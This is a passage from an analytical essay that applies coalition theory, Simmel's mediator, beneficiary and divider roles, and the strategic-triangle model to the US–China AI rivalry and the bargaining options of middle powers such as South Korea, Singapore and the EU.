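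Being the strongest player is a disadvantage here only if that player has less than half of the total. At 4–3–2, A has four points out of nine. If A had five, B and C together could only match it, so every winning pair would have to include A. With six, A could win alone. A small error in estimating A's strength could therefore lead a forecaster to predict that B and C will try to exclude A when neither can win without it.

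### Vinacke and Arkoff's board game

The psychologists Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested the first six types in 1957. Thirty groups of three raced around the outer lanes of a modified pachisi board for a prize of 100 points. The experimenter threw one die for everybody, and each player moved forward by the number thrown multiplied by that player's fixed weight. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, a throw of five moved A forward 20 spaces, B 15 and C 10, so A would win every game in which nobody formed an alliance.

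Any two players could form an alliance at any time by agreeing how to split the prize. The allies added together the spaces they had covered and moved with their combined weight for the rest of the game. B and C would jump from spaces 15 and 10 to space 25, ahead of A. They could overtake A at any point before the finish, and neither could leave the alliance once it had formed.

The groups played 90 games with each set of weights, an average of three per group.

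| Weights (A–B–C) | AB | AC | BC | No pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1–1 | 33 | 17 | 30 | 10 |
| 3–2–2 | 13 | 12 | 64 | 1 |
| 1–2–2 | 24 | 40 | 15 | 11 |
| 3–1–1 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 62 |
| 4–3–2 | 9 | 20 | 59 | 2 |
| 4–2–1 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 60 |

When the players' strengths were 4–3–2, the two weaker players, B and C, combined in 59 of the 90 games. A belonged to a pair in 32% of games, B in 76% and C in 88%. If pairs had formed at random, each player would have been in about two-thirds of them. At 1–2–2, the weakest player, now A, again joined pairs most often, in 64 games. Small differences in the table mean little, because even among three equal players AB formed 33 times and AC only 17.

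Caplow's predictions were fairly accurate overall, but many players made alliances that could not help them. When the weights were 4–2–1, pairs formed in 30 games although A was sure to win alone. In 22 of these games, A gave away part of a prize it could have kept. In the other eight, B and C allied but were still too weak to win. Some players seem not to have understood what the weights meant.

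### Whether players misread their strength

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Arrowood argued in 1960 that a similar misunderstanding explained the result at 4–3–2. Any two players can win the same prize together, so A's larger weight doesn't give it more bargaining power than C has. But Vinacke and Arkoff's players had met several sets of weights, and in some of them a large weight was decisive, so they could easily have assumed that it always was.

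Kelley and Arrowood had 30 groups play only the 4–3–2 game, with fuller instructions. Each group played 10 to 70 games, with an average of 26. B and C combined more often than chance would predict in the first three games, but by the last three the pattern was no different from chance. Wissink (2021), in *Strength-is-Weakness Revisited*, points out that Kelley and Arrowood reported only the first and last three games. This makes it hard to tell how quickly the effect faded or whether it faded in every group.

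Vinacke and three colleagues responded in 1964 by explaining the game to none, some or all of the players. The two weaker players still combined most often, even when everyone had heard that the weights were irrelevant. But the researchers had also explained that the weaker players could beat the strongest by joining forces, which may have encouraged them to do so. In later studies by Henk Wilke and Mauk Mulder, players reported that all three had equal bargaining power, and A was no more confused than the others. Wissink warns that these players chose from a list of statements and may have picked the one that sounded most rational.

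A better test is a game in which nobody can win alone. In 1966 Chertkoff asked players to imagine a political convention where three candidates controlled 40, 30 and 20 votes and a majority could hand out 100 jobs. The two smaller candidates combined most often. In 1974 Chertkoff and Braden ran a similar game about company shareholders, and the strongest player was almost always left out, except in later rounds when the rules gave players more feedback on their offers. That exception supports Kelley and Arrowood's view that experience weakens the effect.

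Kline identified three features of the earlier experiments that could have produced their results. The player with the largest weight had higher status because it could win alone, the first two players to agree won at once, and the prize was worth little. Two experiments in *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) address all three features, although the stakes were still modest. The players were landowners with 4, 3 and 2 acres. A developer would pay €100,000 for at least five acres, so any two could sell together but nobody could sell alone. The players made their first offers at the same time and could compare them before accepting one. They received real money in proportion to their winnings.

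B and C combined in 35 of 52 groups in a university laboratory and in 52 of 80 groups online. These rates, 67% and 65%, are almost identical to the 66% in Vinacke and Arkoff's game. The weakest player, C, won slightly more on average than B and more than twice as much as A, counting groups in which a player got nothing. The laboratory averages were about €18,000 for A, €40,000 for B and €42,000 for C, and the online averages were €19,000, €39,000 and €42,000.

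Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this. In the laboratory, 26 of the 180 participants gave a wrong answer when asked which pairs could form, but excluding those who failed the quiz didn't change the main result. A better explanation is that participants believed players with larger holdings deserved larger shares. In its first offers to C, A asked for an average of 61% of the money in the laboratory and 64% online. C usually didn't wait for A's offer, and sent its own first offer to B about nine times out of ten in the laboratory and 85% of the time online.

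But Gamson was wrong about the shares. When B and C combined in the laboratory, they split the money 57 to 43, not 60 to 40 as his theory predicts. When A and C combined, A took only 54%, far less than the predicted 67%. C got slightly more with A than with B, although A may have been unusually generous in those groups.

Kelley and Arrowood were right that the weights gave no player more bargaining power, but probably wrong about why players cared about the weights. The newer results don't refute their claim about the effect of practice, because each group formed only one coalition. Those results are comparable to Kelley and Arrowood's first few games, in which B and C also combined most often.

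The fairness explanation also implies that people might treat resources differently depending on how a player got them. Wissink, Cantiani and colleagues tested 915 groups with resources split 4–3–2 and concluded in *Strength-is-weakness* (2023) that the effect depends on whether resources give a player a legitimate claim to a place in the coalition.

### Applying the theories to states

A leading state is most likely to face an alliance of the other two if it has less than half of the three states' total strength and the other two expect it to demand a large share. The United States has at least half on the compute figures for late 2025, so Caplow would predict no coalition against it. The leader's demands would matter more on a measure that put the three powers closer together.

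A leader can reduce those demands. In the two landowner experiments, A joined a pair in 20 of the 32 groups where its first offer was more generous than B's, but in only 17 of the 72 groups where B's was more generous. A leader who wants an ally may therefore have to accept a smaller share than its size seems to justify, and to say so before the others start talking to each other.

How much a partner can demand depends on its alternatives as well as its size. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019) found in *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining* that people could identify partners who would settle for less in simple settings where a player's alternatives directly determined its bargaining power. A large country that depends on one supplier for chips might accept worse terms than a small country with several suppliers. In experiments with groups of five,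 Keith Murnighan found that strong players were at a disadvantage only when their strength gave them no extra choice of partners. When it did, they joined winning coalitions more often.

Resentment may also matter more among states than in the laboratory. In a 1954 experiment, two players tended to gang up on a third who had taken an early lead, especially when the result seemed important and they could easily compare themselves with the leader. Wissink rejects this explanation for the newer experiments because a landowner with four acres who cannot sell alone has no lead to resent. The leader of an AI race, however, does have a lead that the others can see.

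#### Uncertain victory and indivisible prizes

In the landowner game, every pair was certain to win, but a real alliance might fail. Suppose C still expects 40% of the prize with B and 33% with A. C should choose A if an alliance with A is more than 1.2 times as likely to win as one with B. If B and C would win half the time, A and C would need to win more than 60% of the time. Chertkoff's convention players included the strongest candidate more often when doing so improved their chances.

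Gamson's theory also assumes that allies can divide the prize. Two governments can split a shipment of chips or the cost of a data centre, but they cannot split being first to build superintelligence. If the stronger partner takes an indivisible prize, C gets nothing from joining either A or B, so it would have to insist on something else, such as money or guaranteed access to the winner's models.

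Access to a model creates a different problem for the theory, because a country can give an ally a copy and keep its own. The others then lose little by adding a member, so they have less reason to look for the winning pair in which they would give up the least. But sole control of the model still could not be shared.

#### Promises that do not bind

Vinacke and Arkoff's rules made alliances permanent. Without such a rule, no division of the prize is stable, because the player left out can always offer one of the other two more. If B and C agree to take 60% and 40%, A can offer C half, and both A and C gain. B, left with nothing, could then offer A 55% and keep 45%. C, now left out, could make a new offer.

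People may also choose different partners when they know an alliance won't last. Preston tested groups of three players, with token values of 4, 3 and 2, who could form temporary coalitions. He expected competitive players with low values to make the mistake of joining the strongest player available, and cooperative players to combine against that player. If he was right about competitive players, a weak state might side with the leader for short-term gains even when the other weak state would be the better partner.

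However, two weaker powers may not always need a promise to act against the strongest. In Hartman's truel experiment, the two weaker players fairly consistently attacked the strongest available target. If each has its own reason to oppose the leader, their actions can look like an alliance even though neither has agreed to anything. Acting without an agreement works better for attacking the leader than for sharing the proceeds, which requires one.

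#### The partner as the next threat

States have to live with their allies after a victory, whereas board-game players can split the prize and leave. Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, and B and C defeat A, whose strength disappears. C then faces B alone, with two points against three. Joining A against B would leave C even worse off, with two against four. C should therefore refuse both alliances. B should refuse A for the same reason, so no pair wants to ally and all three powers survive. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) studies how ruling coalitions form when their members face a similar danger from one another.

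Dividing A's strength would help C only if C received most of it. To draw level with B, C would need 2.5 of A's four points, or 62.5%, while Gamson's rule would give it 40%. B has little reason to agree to 62.5%, because anything above that would make C the stronger of the two. An alliance at 3–2–2 is less dangerous, since B and C start as equals and can stay equal by taking half each.

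## Working out what the third party gains: mediator, beneficiary or divider

Coalition theory predicts whom a third player will join. A player who joins neither of the others may still settle their quarrel, profit from it, or have started it. *The Sociology of Georg Simmel* treats these as separate roles, and any of the three players, including the strongest, can take them. Simmel allows that such patterns can also appear in larger groups, which makes them easier to apply to AI, where dozens of countries are outside the US–China pair.

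### Simmel's three roles

A mediator passes each side's case to the other without the anger that came with it. Simmel's main example is the English boards of conciliation, where employers and workers negotiated under a neutral chairman and kept the final decision. If they chose an arbitrator instead, they gave up that decision, so both had to trust the arbitrator's judgement beforehand.

Mediators may be neutral because they have no stake in the dispute or because they have equal ties to both sides. Medieval Italian cities often brought in judges from elsewhere, who had no part in local feuds. Bishops could sometimes mediate between the pope and a local ruler because they had obligations to both. Simmel thinks equal ties are the weaker basis, since each side tends to doubt that the ties are equal. Even a neutral mediator will fail unless both sides believe peace is worth having.

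The "rejoicing third" benefits from a quarrel it didn't start. It may not have to do anything, because one side sometimes helps it just to annoy the other. Simmel attributes some English laws protecting workers partly to the Tories' resentment of Liberal manufacturers. The third party usually gains more when both sides want its support and it can set conditions for giving it.

The third party can demand concessions for its support only if it is free to back either side. In the German parliament of Simmel's day, nobody would offer the Social Democrats concessions for their votes on a wheat tariff, because their programme already committed them to oppose it. The Centre Party had no fixed position, so both sides had to compete for its votes. A small third party also needs the other two to be closely matched. Five votes can decide a contest that stands at 48 to 47, but not one at 75 to 15.

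The third party loses its advantage when the other two settle their dispute, even if they don't become friends. English craft unions used to fight over which trade should do new industrial work, and an employer could threaten each trade with cheaper replacements from another. The proposed remedy was for unions and employers to agree on one wage for each job, whichever trade did it. Employers would still be able to choose between the trades, but would no longer save on wages by doing so.

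A divider starts the quarrel, or keeps two possible allies from uniting. The Norman kings of England scattered the manors of their most powerful vassals over as many as 21 counties, so that no vassal could build a compact territory. The Incas split each conquered tribe in half, put a supervisor over each half, and ranked one slightly above the other. Supervisors of equal rank might have shared command, and one of much lower rank would have obeyed the other, but the small difference made them rivals.

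A harsher method is to back the stronger of two opponents until the weaker is gone, then turn on the survivor. This reverses the usual advice for a truel, which is to remove the stronger rival first, and it makes sense only for a divider who could easily beat either opponent alone. Dividers also need some jealousy or distrust to exploit. An attempt to set Aboriginal Australians against each other with unequal gifts failed because they shared out everything they received.

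### Brokers who separate and brokers who join

Burt (2000), in *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, applies the idea of the rejoicing third to people who aren't quarrelling. A "structural hole" is a gap between groups that pay little attention to each other. Someone with contacts on both sides hears news early and has some control over what passes between the groups. Burt compares two people, James and Robert, who each have six strong ties and one weak one. James's ties are all within one group, while Robert's reach three. On a measure of how much indirect contact runs through a person, Robert scores 47.0 and James 5.2. Robert has a reason to keep the groups apart, because he would matter less if they dealt with each other directly.

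The management scholar David Obstfeld described the opposite kind of broker, the *tertius iungens* or "third who joins", in a 2005 study of a Detroit carmaker. According to AcaWiki's *Social networks, the tertius iungens orientation, and involvement in innovation*, he surveyed 440 professional staff in one division and received 152 responses. Staff who were more inclined to introduce colleagues or help them work together were more involved in the division's innovations, as were staff whose contacts already knew one another. Obstfeld argues that separated groups may produce more new ideas, but people have to cooperate to carry them out. The study covers a single company, and cause and effect could be reversed, since people who work on many projects have more colleagues to introduce.

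*Brokerage as a process* (Obstfeld, Borgatti and Davis, 2014) distinguishes a broker's position from the broker's behaviour. The distinction is useful for analysing states. Singapore could act as a broker because it has close ties to both Washington and Beijing, but those ties don't show whether it would bring the two governments together or benefit from keeping them apart.

### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organisation

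The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and computing infrastructure that AI needs. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a critical article from the French outlet Mediapart, lists six founding partners: Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia.

The EU at first stayed out of Pax Silica, the US-led initiative to secure AI and chip supply chains. On 23 June 2026 Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, signed its declaration in Washington, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the same day. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were already members. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the EU's entry on 25 June, according to CNA's *EU joins US-led 'Pax Silica' on securing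 AI, chip supply chains*.

*EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) appeared in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. It names Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama as the countries due to bring the total to 24 that week. It also cites a Euronews report that France had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", and that the Commission regards the declaration as a political statement without legal force.

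China announced its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva describes it as an intergovernmental body for AI governance and cooperation, with 29 founding members. Pax Silica offers access to supplies, while the Chinese organisation offers a seat in an institution. A country might reasonably want both, and Yurieva thinks some may join both. Membership of one is therefore weak evidence that a country has rejected the other.

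### Whether a third party can mediate

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) argues that mediators have an opening because AI systems are hard to understand. Even engineers with full access to a large model often cannot explain why it produced a particular output, so governments rely on tests, audits and certificates. Since the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's capabilities or promises, a technically competent country with a good reputation could certify them. Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India.

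Tran's model for this is medicine, where regulators approved drugs on the strength of clinical trials without fully understanding how the drugs worked. But a drug regulator can demand the trial data and keep a product off the market, and Singapore has no such power over an American military model. It could inspect one only if Washington let it, and Tran says governments now treat disclosing model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as a security risk. Secrecy about the models makes a certifier more useful, but it also gives both leading powers a reason to refuse one.

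The third parties in the three case studies had some influence, but none of them verified an American promise for China or a Chinese promise for the United States. Singapore's AI governance framework, first published in 2019, helps reconcile rules from several international bodies, and industry groups have adopted it as a template. India used the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi to shift discussion of AI from security towards development. South Korea mainly bargained for its own chipmakers.

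All three countries have also signed the Pax Silica declaration. This gives Beijing a reason to doubt that their ties to the two sides are equal, but it doesn't disqualify them, since the declaration isn't binding.

A third party could play a more modest role, such as hosting talks and keeping a public record of what each side promised. Burt reviews the argument that two people trust each other more when they have mutual acquaintances who would hear of a betrayal. A host could make a broken promise more embarrassing without inspecting anyone's models. But Burt also reports that tightly connected networks are as strongly associated with distrust as with trust. The United States and China also have many direct links, so a host could not control much of what each learned about the other.

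### What the courted states gain

Third parties have too little compute to win concessions just by backing one side, so they have to offer something more specific, such as a component, a site with cheap energy, or a large market.

South Korea makes over 60% of the world's memory chips, by Tran's figures, and more than half of its chip exports in 2024 went to China. When American export controls threatened Korean factories in China, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying them with American equipment. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust before committing billions of dollars. Tran presents this as successful hedging, in which a country keeps its ties to both sides and delays irreversible choices. But South Korea wouldn't have needed the waivers without the rivalry, so they reduced a loss rather than producing a gain. By mid-2025 the Trump administration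 was signalling that it might withdraw them.

The Emirates look more like beneficiaries. By November 2025 a data centre in the American Stargate initiative was under construction in Abu Dhabi. It is harder to say how much the Emirates owe this to the rivalry, because American companies also wanted energy and capital and might have built there even if China had shown no interest.

Some countries benefit without bargaining. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that China may be releasing strong models openly to take market share from American companies. Anyone who downloads one gains from the rivalry, much as English workers gained from the Tories' dislike of manufacturers, but has no say in whether that benefit continues. China might stop releasing such models if misuse became harmful enough.

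AI Frontiers also argues that how far middle powers can play one leader off against the other depends on what the leaders are racing for. If both leaders mainly want to sell AI, a country with money or a useful niche can deal with both. If both see AI as a weapon, each will share its best systems only with a trusted circle, and middle powers will have to pick a patron. If the United States restricts access while China sells freely, middle powers must choose between expensive access to frontier systems and cheaper, less advanced ones.

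### Who might be dividing whom

Some critics see Pax Silica as a way to keep middle powers dependent. Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed it, told the *Financial Times* that it would help shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. In XYZ.pl's account, he said the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" could encourage countries to invest in duplicate, inefficient projects. The French government may see such projects as a route to independence. If Pax Silica is meant to stop middle powers from building an alternative together, it resembles the Norman kings' scattering of manors. The *Global Times* has an obvious interest in warning Europeans about dependence on America, but infoLibre makes much the same complaint from inside Europe.

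Still, the evidence that Washington is deliberately dividing them is weak. Washington admitted the EU as a body, whereas a government determined to divide Europe would have dealt only with separate governments. Pax Silica also brings together Japan and South Korea, which distrust each other over technology. Helberg may simply believe that duplication is wasteful. The American role seems closer to that of a broker Obstfeld describes, who brings others together but continues to coordinate them. That could also leave the members dependent, if they cooperate only through Washington.

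The Biden administration's AI diffusion framework of early 2025 is a better example of how division might work. It sorted countries into tiers, and only the top tier, which included South Korea, could import large numbers of advanced chips. A country outside that tier had reason to seek its own promotion before joining others to demand better terms for everyone, much as the Inca supervisors competed over rank. AI Frontiers interprets the framework as an attempt to build alliances by attaching conditions to exports, so any division may have been a side effect. The US government had rescinded the framework by July 2025.

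A middle power could also inflame the US–China rivalry, for example by passing each leader alarming claims about the other. Tran's cases include nothing like this, though a competent divider would try to stay hidden. The strategy could backfire. Some rivalry makes both leaders compete for the middle power's support, but too much may persuade them to treat AI as a weapon. The middle power would then have to choose one patron and lose the other's offers.

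### Whether a dependent state has anything to sell

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several sources. AI Frontiers raises the serious objection that strategies of this kind all require compute and advanced models that the great powers control. A country that runs on American chips, for example, cannot easily threaten to break with the United States.

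A simple calculation shows when the objection holds. Let *v* be the value to a country of China's best offer, and *k* the loss it would suffer by giving up American suppliers. To keep the country on its side, Washington has to offer about

*v* − *k*

or nothing if *k* is larger than *v*. (It will also refuse to pay more than the country is worth to it.) If *v* is 60 and *k* is 20, the country can ask for 40. If *k* rises to 70, it gets nothing, although China's offer is as generous as before. If China stops bidding, *v* falls to zero and so does the price, which is Simmel's point about settlement.

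The objection is therefore right about countries with a high *k*, but *k* can change. A country that lowers it can ask Washington for more even if it never intends to leave. The four strategies affect this bargaining position differently.

| Strategy | Effect on the country's bargaining position | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Gives it something to withhold from either leader | Customers develop another supplier |
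| Align | Brings access now, but raises the cost of leaving later | The patron changes the terms |
| Share sovereignty | Lowers the cost of leaving if the partners build usable alternatives | Partners make separate deals |
| Hedge | Lowers the cost of leaving and keeps a second bidder | A leader demands exclusivity in return for access |

The calculation leaves out an advantage of specialising. A country that supplies something essential can threaten to withhold it even if China makes no offer, so its leverage could survive a US–China settlement. South Korea's memory chips give it this leverage. But its factories in China need American equipment, so Washington can threaten it in return, and the outcome depends on which side could hold out longer.

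The EU is trying both to align with the United States and to stay independent. It adopted a package of technological sovereignty measures weeks before it signed the Pax Silica declaration. Because the declaration isn't legally binding, the EU can continue with those measures, but it also gets no enforceable claim to American chips. Its dependence doesn't seem to be falling quickly. Yurieva reports that EU-based private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and $6.21 billion into American ones, and that companies from outside the EU own much of the AI infrastructure being built in the EU. European governments could lower *k* by making sure they could run their essential services on other suppliers' systems, which would cost far less than matching the American frontier.

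## Classifying the triangle of relations

A party's bargaining position in a triangle depends on all three relations, including the one between the other two parties. The strategic triangle model classifies trios of states by which relations are friendly and which are hostile.

### Conditions and patterns

In 1981 Dittmer required only mutual recognition and linked relations. Dittmer (2014), in *Japan, China and the American Pivot*, sets stricter conditions. Alliances and ideology must leave each state reasonably free to manoeuvre, and each state must matter enough that the strategic balance would shift critically if it changed sides. A firm American ally that supplies both leaders could pass the 1981 test and fail the later one. Dittmer doesn't apply the condition about freedom to manoeuvre very strictly, though. His main example in 2014 is the triangle of the United States, China and Japan,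 and Japan has had a security alliance with the United States since 1952.

If each relation is either friendly (+) or hostile (−), there are eight combinations, or four patterns if we ignore which state is which. Dittmer's 1981 article named three of these patterns, and he later added the "unit veto", in which all three states are hostile to each other.

| Pattern | A–B | A–C | B–C | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
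| Ménage à trois | + | + | + | Three friends |
| Romantic triangle | + | + | − | A is the pivot, B and C are wings |
| Stable marriage | + | − | − | A and B are partners, C is the outcast |
| Unit veto | − | − | − | Three foes |

The outcast can be a powerful player. *Interactive model of the China-US-Russia triangle relationship* (Yagodka and Wang, 2024) classifies that triangle as a stable marriage between China and Russia, with the United States as the outcast.

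### Ranking the positions

Under Dittmer's rules, each player wants good relations with both of the others, or failing that with one, and tries to avoid being on bad terms with both. A pivot and a friend would be equally well off by these rules alone, because each is on good terms with both other players. But a pivot can get more out of the other two because they compete for its favour, while the other two could combine against a friend.

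The political scientist Pao Tzong-ho turned this reasoning into a score. *Taiwan's Alternative Counterplots For Present Taiwan-U.S.-China Triangle Relations* (Ho and Liu, 2007) describes how it works. Each relation counts as +1 if it is friendly and −1 if it is hostile, and a player's score is the sum of its own two relations minus the relation between the other two players. The pivot gets 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3, and the outcast gets −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The last column of the table lists the single changes that would raise each player's score.

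| Position | Own relations | Relation between the other two | Score | How to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | + + | − | 3 | Cannot; should keep both friends |
| Friend | + + | + | 1 | Set the other two against each other |
| Partner | + − | − | 1 | Make peace with the outcast |
| Wing | + − | + | −1 | Make peace with the other wing, or separate it from the pivot |
| Foe | − − | − | −1 | Make peace with either of the others |
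| Outcast | − − | + | −3 | Make peace with one partner, or separate the partners |

Scholars disagree about whether it is better to be a friend or a partner. Pao scores them equally. Narii (2017), in *The Impact of Trump Politics on US-China-Taiwan Relations*, reports that Yu-Shan Wu ranks positions by how many friendly relations a player has and by how the other two get on, which puts the friend ahead. Dittmer puts the partner ahead, arguing that a player's satisfaction depends partly on how dissatisfied the others are. Two allies facing an isolated rival should therefore welcome a general reconciliation if Wu is right, but resist it if Dittmer is.

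Each partner would do better still if it alone made peace with the outcast. If A does so and B doesn't, A rises from 1 to 3 and B falls from 1 to −1. Both partners therefore have a reason to make peace with the outcast first, and to worry about what the other is discussing with it.

A pivot has nothing to gain from any change, but it can easily push its advantage too far. Hallenberg and Karlsson, in *A new strategic triangle*, quote Henry Kissinger's advice that a pivot should stay closer to each rival than they are to each other without seeming to use one against the other, which would invite retaliation or blackmail. *Managing the Strategic Triangle* (Levin and Pollack, 1984) summarises a 1983 workshop whose participants generally agreed that too manipulative an approach can easily backfire. Dittmer thinks a pivot also has to mediate between the wings. A pivot that did this too well would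 create a ménage and lose two points. Some states might not mind. Wu, in *Unintending Pivot*, finds that powers already satisfied with their position are more interested in a ménage than in being the pivot.

The outcast has more choices, and choices with the same score can differ in difficulty and risk. Making peace with one partner raises its score to −1, and so does separating the partners. Ho and Liu considered both options for Taiwan, which they saw as the outcast in 2005. They thought Taiwan would struggle to divide Washington and Beijing, and would anger both if it were caught trying. They thought mending relations with one of them would be easier, and that mending relations with both was the best long-term aim.

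### Structural balance

The psychologist Fritz Heider argued in 1946 that people are uncomfortable when their likes and dislikes don't fit together, for example when two of their friends hate each other. Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary expressed this mathematically in 1956. A triangle is balanced, and should last, if the product of its three signs is positive. The ménage and the marriage are balanced, while the romantic triangle and the unit veto are not. *Triangles in Networks* applies the idea to rivalries between states, and so predicts that a marriage will last longer than either unbalanced pattern.

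In a romantic triangle, each wing has a friend who is also its enemy's friend. A wing can demand that the pivot choose, which leads to a marriage if the pivot gives in, or it can stop treating the other wing as an enemy, which leads to a ménage. Balance theory doesn't predict which will happen. In a unit veto, every pair has an enemy in common, so two of the three should eventually join forces.

Pao's scores lead to different predictions. Whenever two hostile players make peace, each gains two points and the third loses two. Every hostile pair therefore has a reason to reconcile, and the triangle should move step by step towards a ménage.

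| Pattern | Product of signs | What should follow, by structural balance | What should follow, by Pao's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | + | No change | No change |
| Romantic triangle | − | Ménage or marriage | Ménage |
| Stable marriage | + | No change | Romantic triangle |
| Unit veto | − | Marriage | Marriage |

Both theories predict that a romantic triangle will end, although every player wants to be the pivot. The pivot benefits at the expense of the two wings, and they can end the arrangement by making peace with each other without the pivot's consent.

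The theories disagree about the marriage. In balance theory, the friend of my enemy is my enemy, so the outcast should stay hostile to both partners. Wu accepts this as the usual rule, but Narii reports an exception Wu adds for cases where my enemy's friend is powerful or doesn't seem firmly committed. I may then try to win it over and break up the alliance. Heider was describing what people find comfortable, but a calculating government might accept some discomfort to escape isolation.

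Pao later compared the patterns on five measures of stability and ranked the romantic triangle above the marriage, the opposite of what balance theory implies. His case is weaker than it looks, because three of the measures (the total score, the combined distance from the pivot's score and the share of hostile relations) only restate how many of the relations are friendly, and the romantic triangle has more friendly relations. The two patterns tie on the inequality of the scores, and the marriage does better on the number of players with positive scores, with two to the romantic triangle's one.

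Dittmer disagrees with both theories about the ménage, calling it relatively unstable and transient. His ranking suggests why, since each of the three friends would rather be a pivot or a partner. Pao answers that a friend can become the pivot only by turning the other two against each other. All three have the same ambition and none wants its own friendships to suffer, so they stay as they are.

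Ho and Liu checked the predictions against relations between Taiwan, the United States and China from May 1999 to 2005. They found nine phases: five marriages, three romantic triangles and one ménage. All three romantic triangles turned into marriages, which fits balance theory but not Pao's path. But the marriages were not very stable, and only the last one, in 2004 and 2005, outlasted the longest romantic triangle, which ran for about eighteen months. The ménage lasted about six months, as Dittmer would expect. The evidence covers one triangle over less than seven years, and the count depends heavily on how Ho and Liu classified each phase.

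### Degrees of friendship

Two states can trade heavily while preparing for war with each other, and a single plus or minus sign cannot show both. Narii points out that neither Dittmer nor his successors gave an explicit test for whether a relation is friendly. Researchers judge this by changes of leader, agreements, new policies and the amount of contact, and they reach different answers. Pao saw a ménage between Taiwan, the United States and China in 1998, while Ho and Liu saw a romantic triangle with China as the pivot. Wu (2005) argued that the triangle was moving towards a marriage between the United States and Taiwan. Ho and Liu classify the same period as a marriage between the United States and China, with Taiwan as the outcast.

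AI policy would be no easier to classify. An analyst who judged US–China relations by sales of Nvidia's H20 chip would have classified them as hostile in April 2025 and friendly by the end of that summer.

Dittmer defends the simplification on the grounds that military planners, insurers and banks routinely make it too. That seems fair for a decision that is itself yes or no, such as whether to insure a shipment, but less so for a forecast. A better reply is to put degrees into Pao's formula. Suppose relations run from −1 to +1, and A's relation with B is 0.8, A's with C is 0.2, and B's with C is −0.5. A then scores 1.5, B 0.1 and C −1.1. Signs alone would give both wings, B and C, a score of −1, but with degrees C's position is much worse than B's. The analyst would still have to estimate the numbers, and the same disagreements would return.

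### Unequal players

A friendly relation with a superpower is presumably worth more than one with a small state. Narii gives a version of the formula, from work by Brantly Womack and others, that weights each relation by the other party's power. If *b* and *c* are the strengths of B and C, A's score is

*b*(AB) + *c*(AC) − ½(*b* + *c*)(BC)

where AB, AC and BC are the three relations, each +1 or −1. The table gives some results for strengths of 4, 3 and 2.

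| Pattern | A (4) | B (3) | C (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage of A and B | 3.5 | 5 | −10.5 |
| Marriage of A and C | 1.5 | −9 | 4.5 |
| Marriage of B and C | −7.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ménage à trois | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

A and B are each other's best ally, and C is left out. Gamson's theory predicts that B and C will combine at these strengths, as they usually did in the experiments. The predictions differ because Gamson's players divide a fixed prize, so a strong partner takes a larger share, while in this formula a strong friend is more useful. An analyst therefore has to decide whether the allies would be dividing a limited good, such as a shipment of chips, or relying on each other for protection.

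Dittmer expects the strongest state to be the pivot because it is the best qualified, but by this formula the weakest has the most to gain from the position. Moving from a ménage to the pivot position adds 7 points for C, 6 for B and 5 for A. *Pivot, Hedger, or Partner* (Wu 2017) lists the pivot among the few roles open to a lesser power caught between two great ones. Narii classifies Taiwan as the pivot late in Barack Obama's presidency, when it was on good terms with both Washington and Beijing but they were on bad terms with each other. Taiwan lost the position after a new government took office there in 2016 and Beijing cut off contact.

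Inequality may also affect which wing a pivot abandons, but scholars disagree about how. Ho and Liu argue that the United States, when forced to choose, tends to side with China because China is stronger than Taiwan. Wu argued in 2005 that a reluctant pivot leans towards the weaker wing, especially when the stronger one is becoming a threat. In *Unintending Pivot*, he attributes the choice to domestic politics instead.

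### Whether the scheme predicts anything

Any three states that meet the conditions will fit one of the four patterns, so a good fit is no evidence for the theory. Adding differences in power makes this worse by increasing the number of types, as in the 32-type version that Yagodka and Wang describe. Dittmer's own predictions can also be hard to test. If one state grows faster than the other two, he expects them to compete for its friendship or, if they cannot agree terms with it, to combine against it, which covers almost anything they might do.

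Even if the labels cannot be wrong, a prediction based on them can be, as Pao's was in Ho and Liu's study. Shao (2016), in *A Trial Study of Simulation Politics*, tried a more controlled test in which volunteers played decision-makers and negotiated with each other. Kowert and Walker (2014), in *Patterns of Role Transition*, accept that a change in one relation puts pressure on the other two, but argue that domestic politics can make an unstable triangle temporarily stable, because governments absorbed in affairs at home respond less to signals from abroad. This helps predict when a triangle will resist change only if the analyst decides which governments are inward-looking before seeing what they do.

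The same discipline would make the triangle more useful for AI. Suppose an analyst classifies a third power as the pivot between Washington and Beijing. Pao's scores predict that the two leading powers will make peace, but in balance theory, one of them may also force the third power to choose sides. If Washington began to sell advanced chips only to countries that gave up Chinese suppliers, that would be evidence for balance theory and against Pao's scores.

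## Testing the triangle on the Cold War

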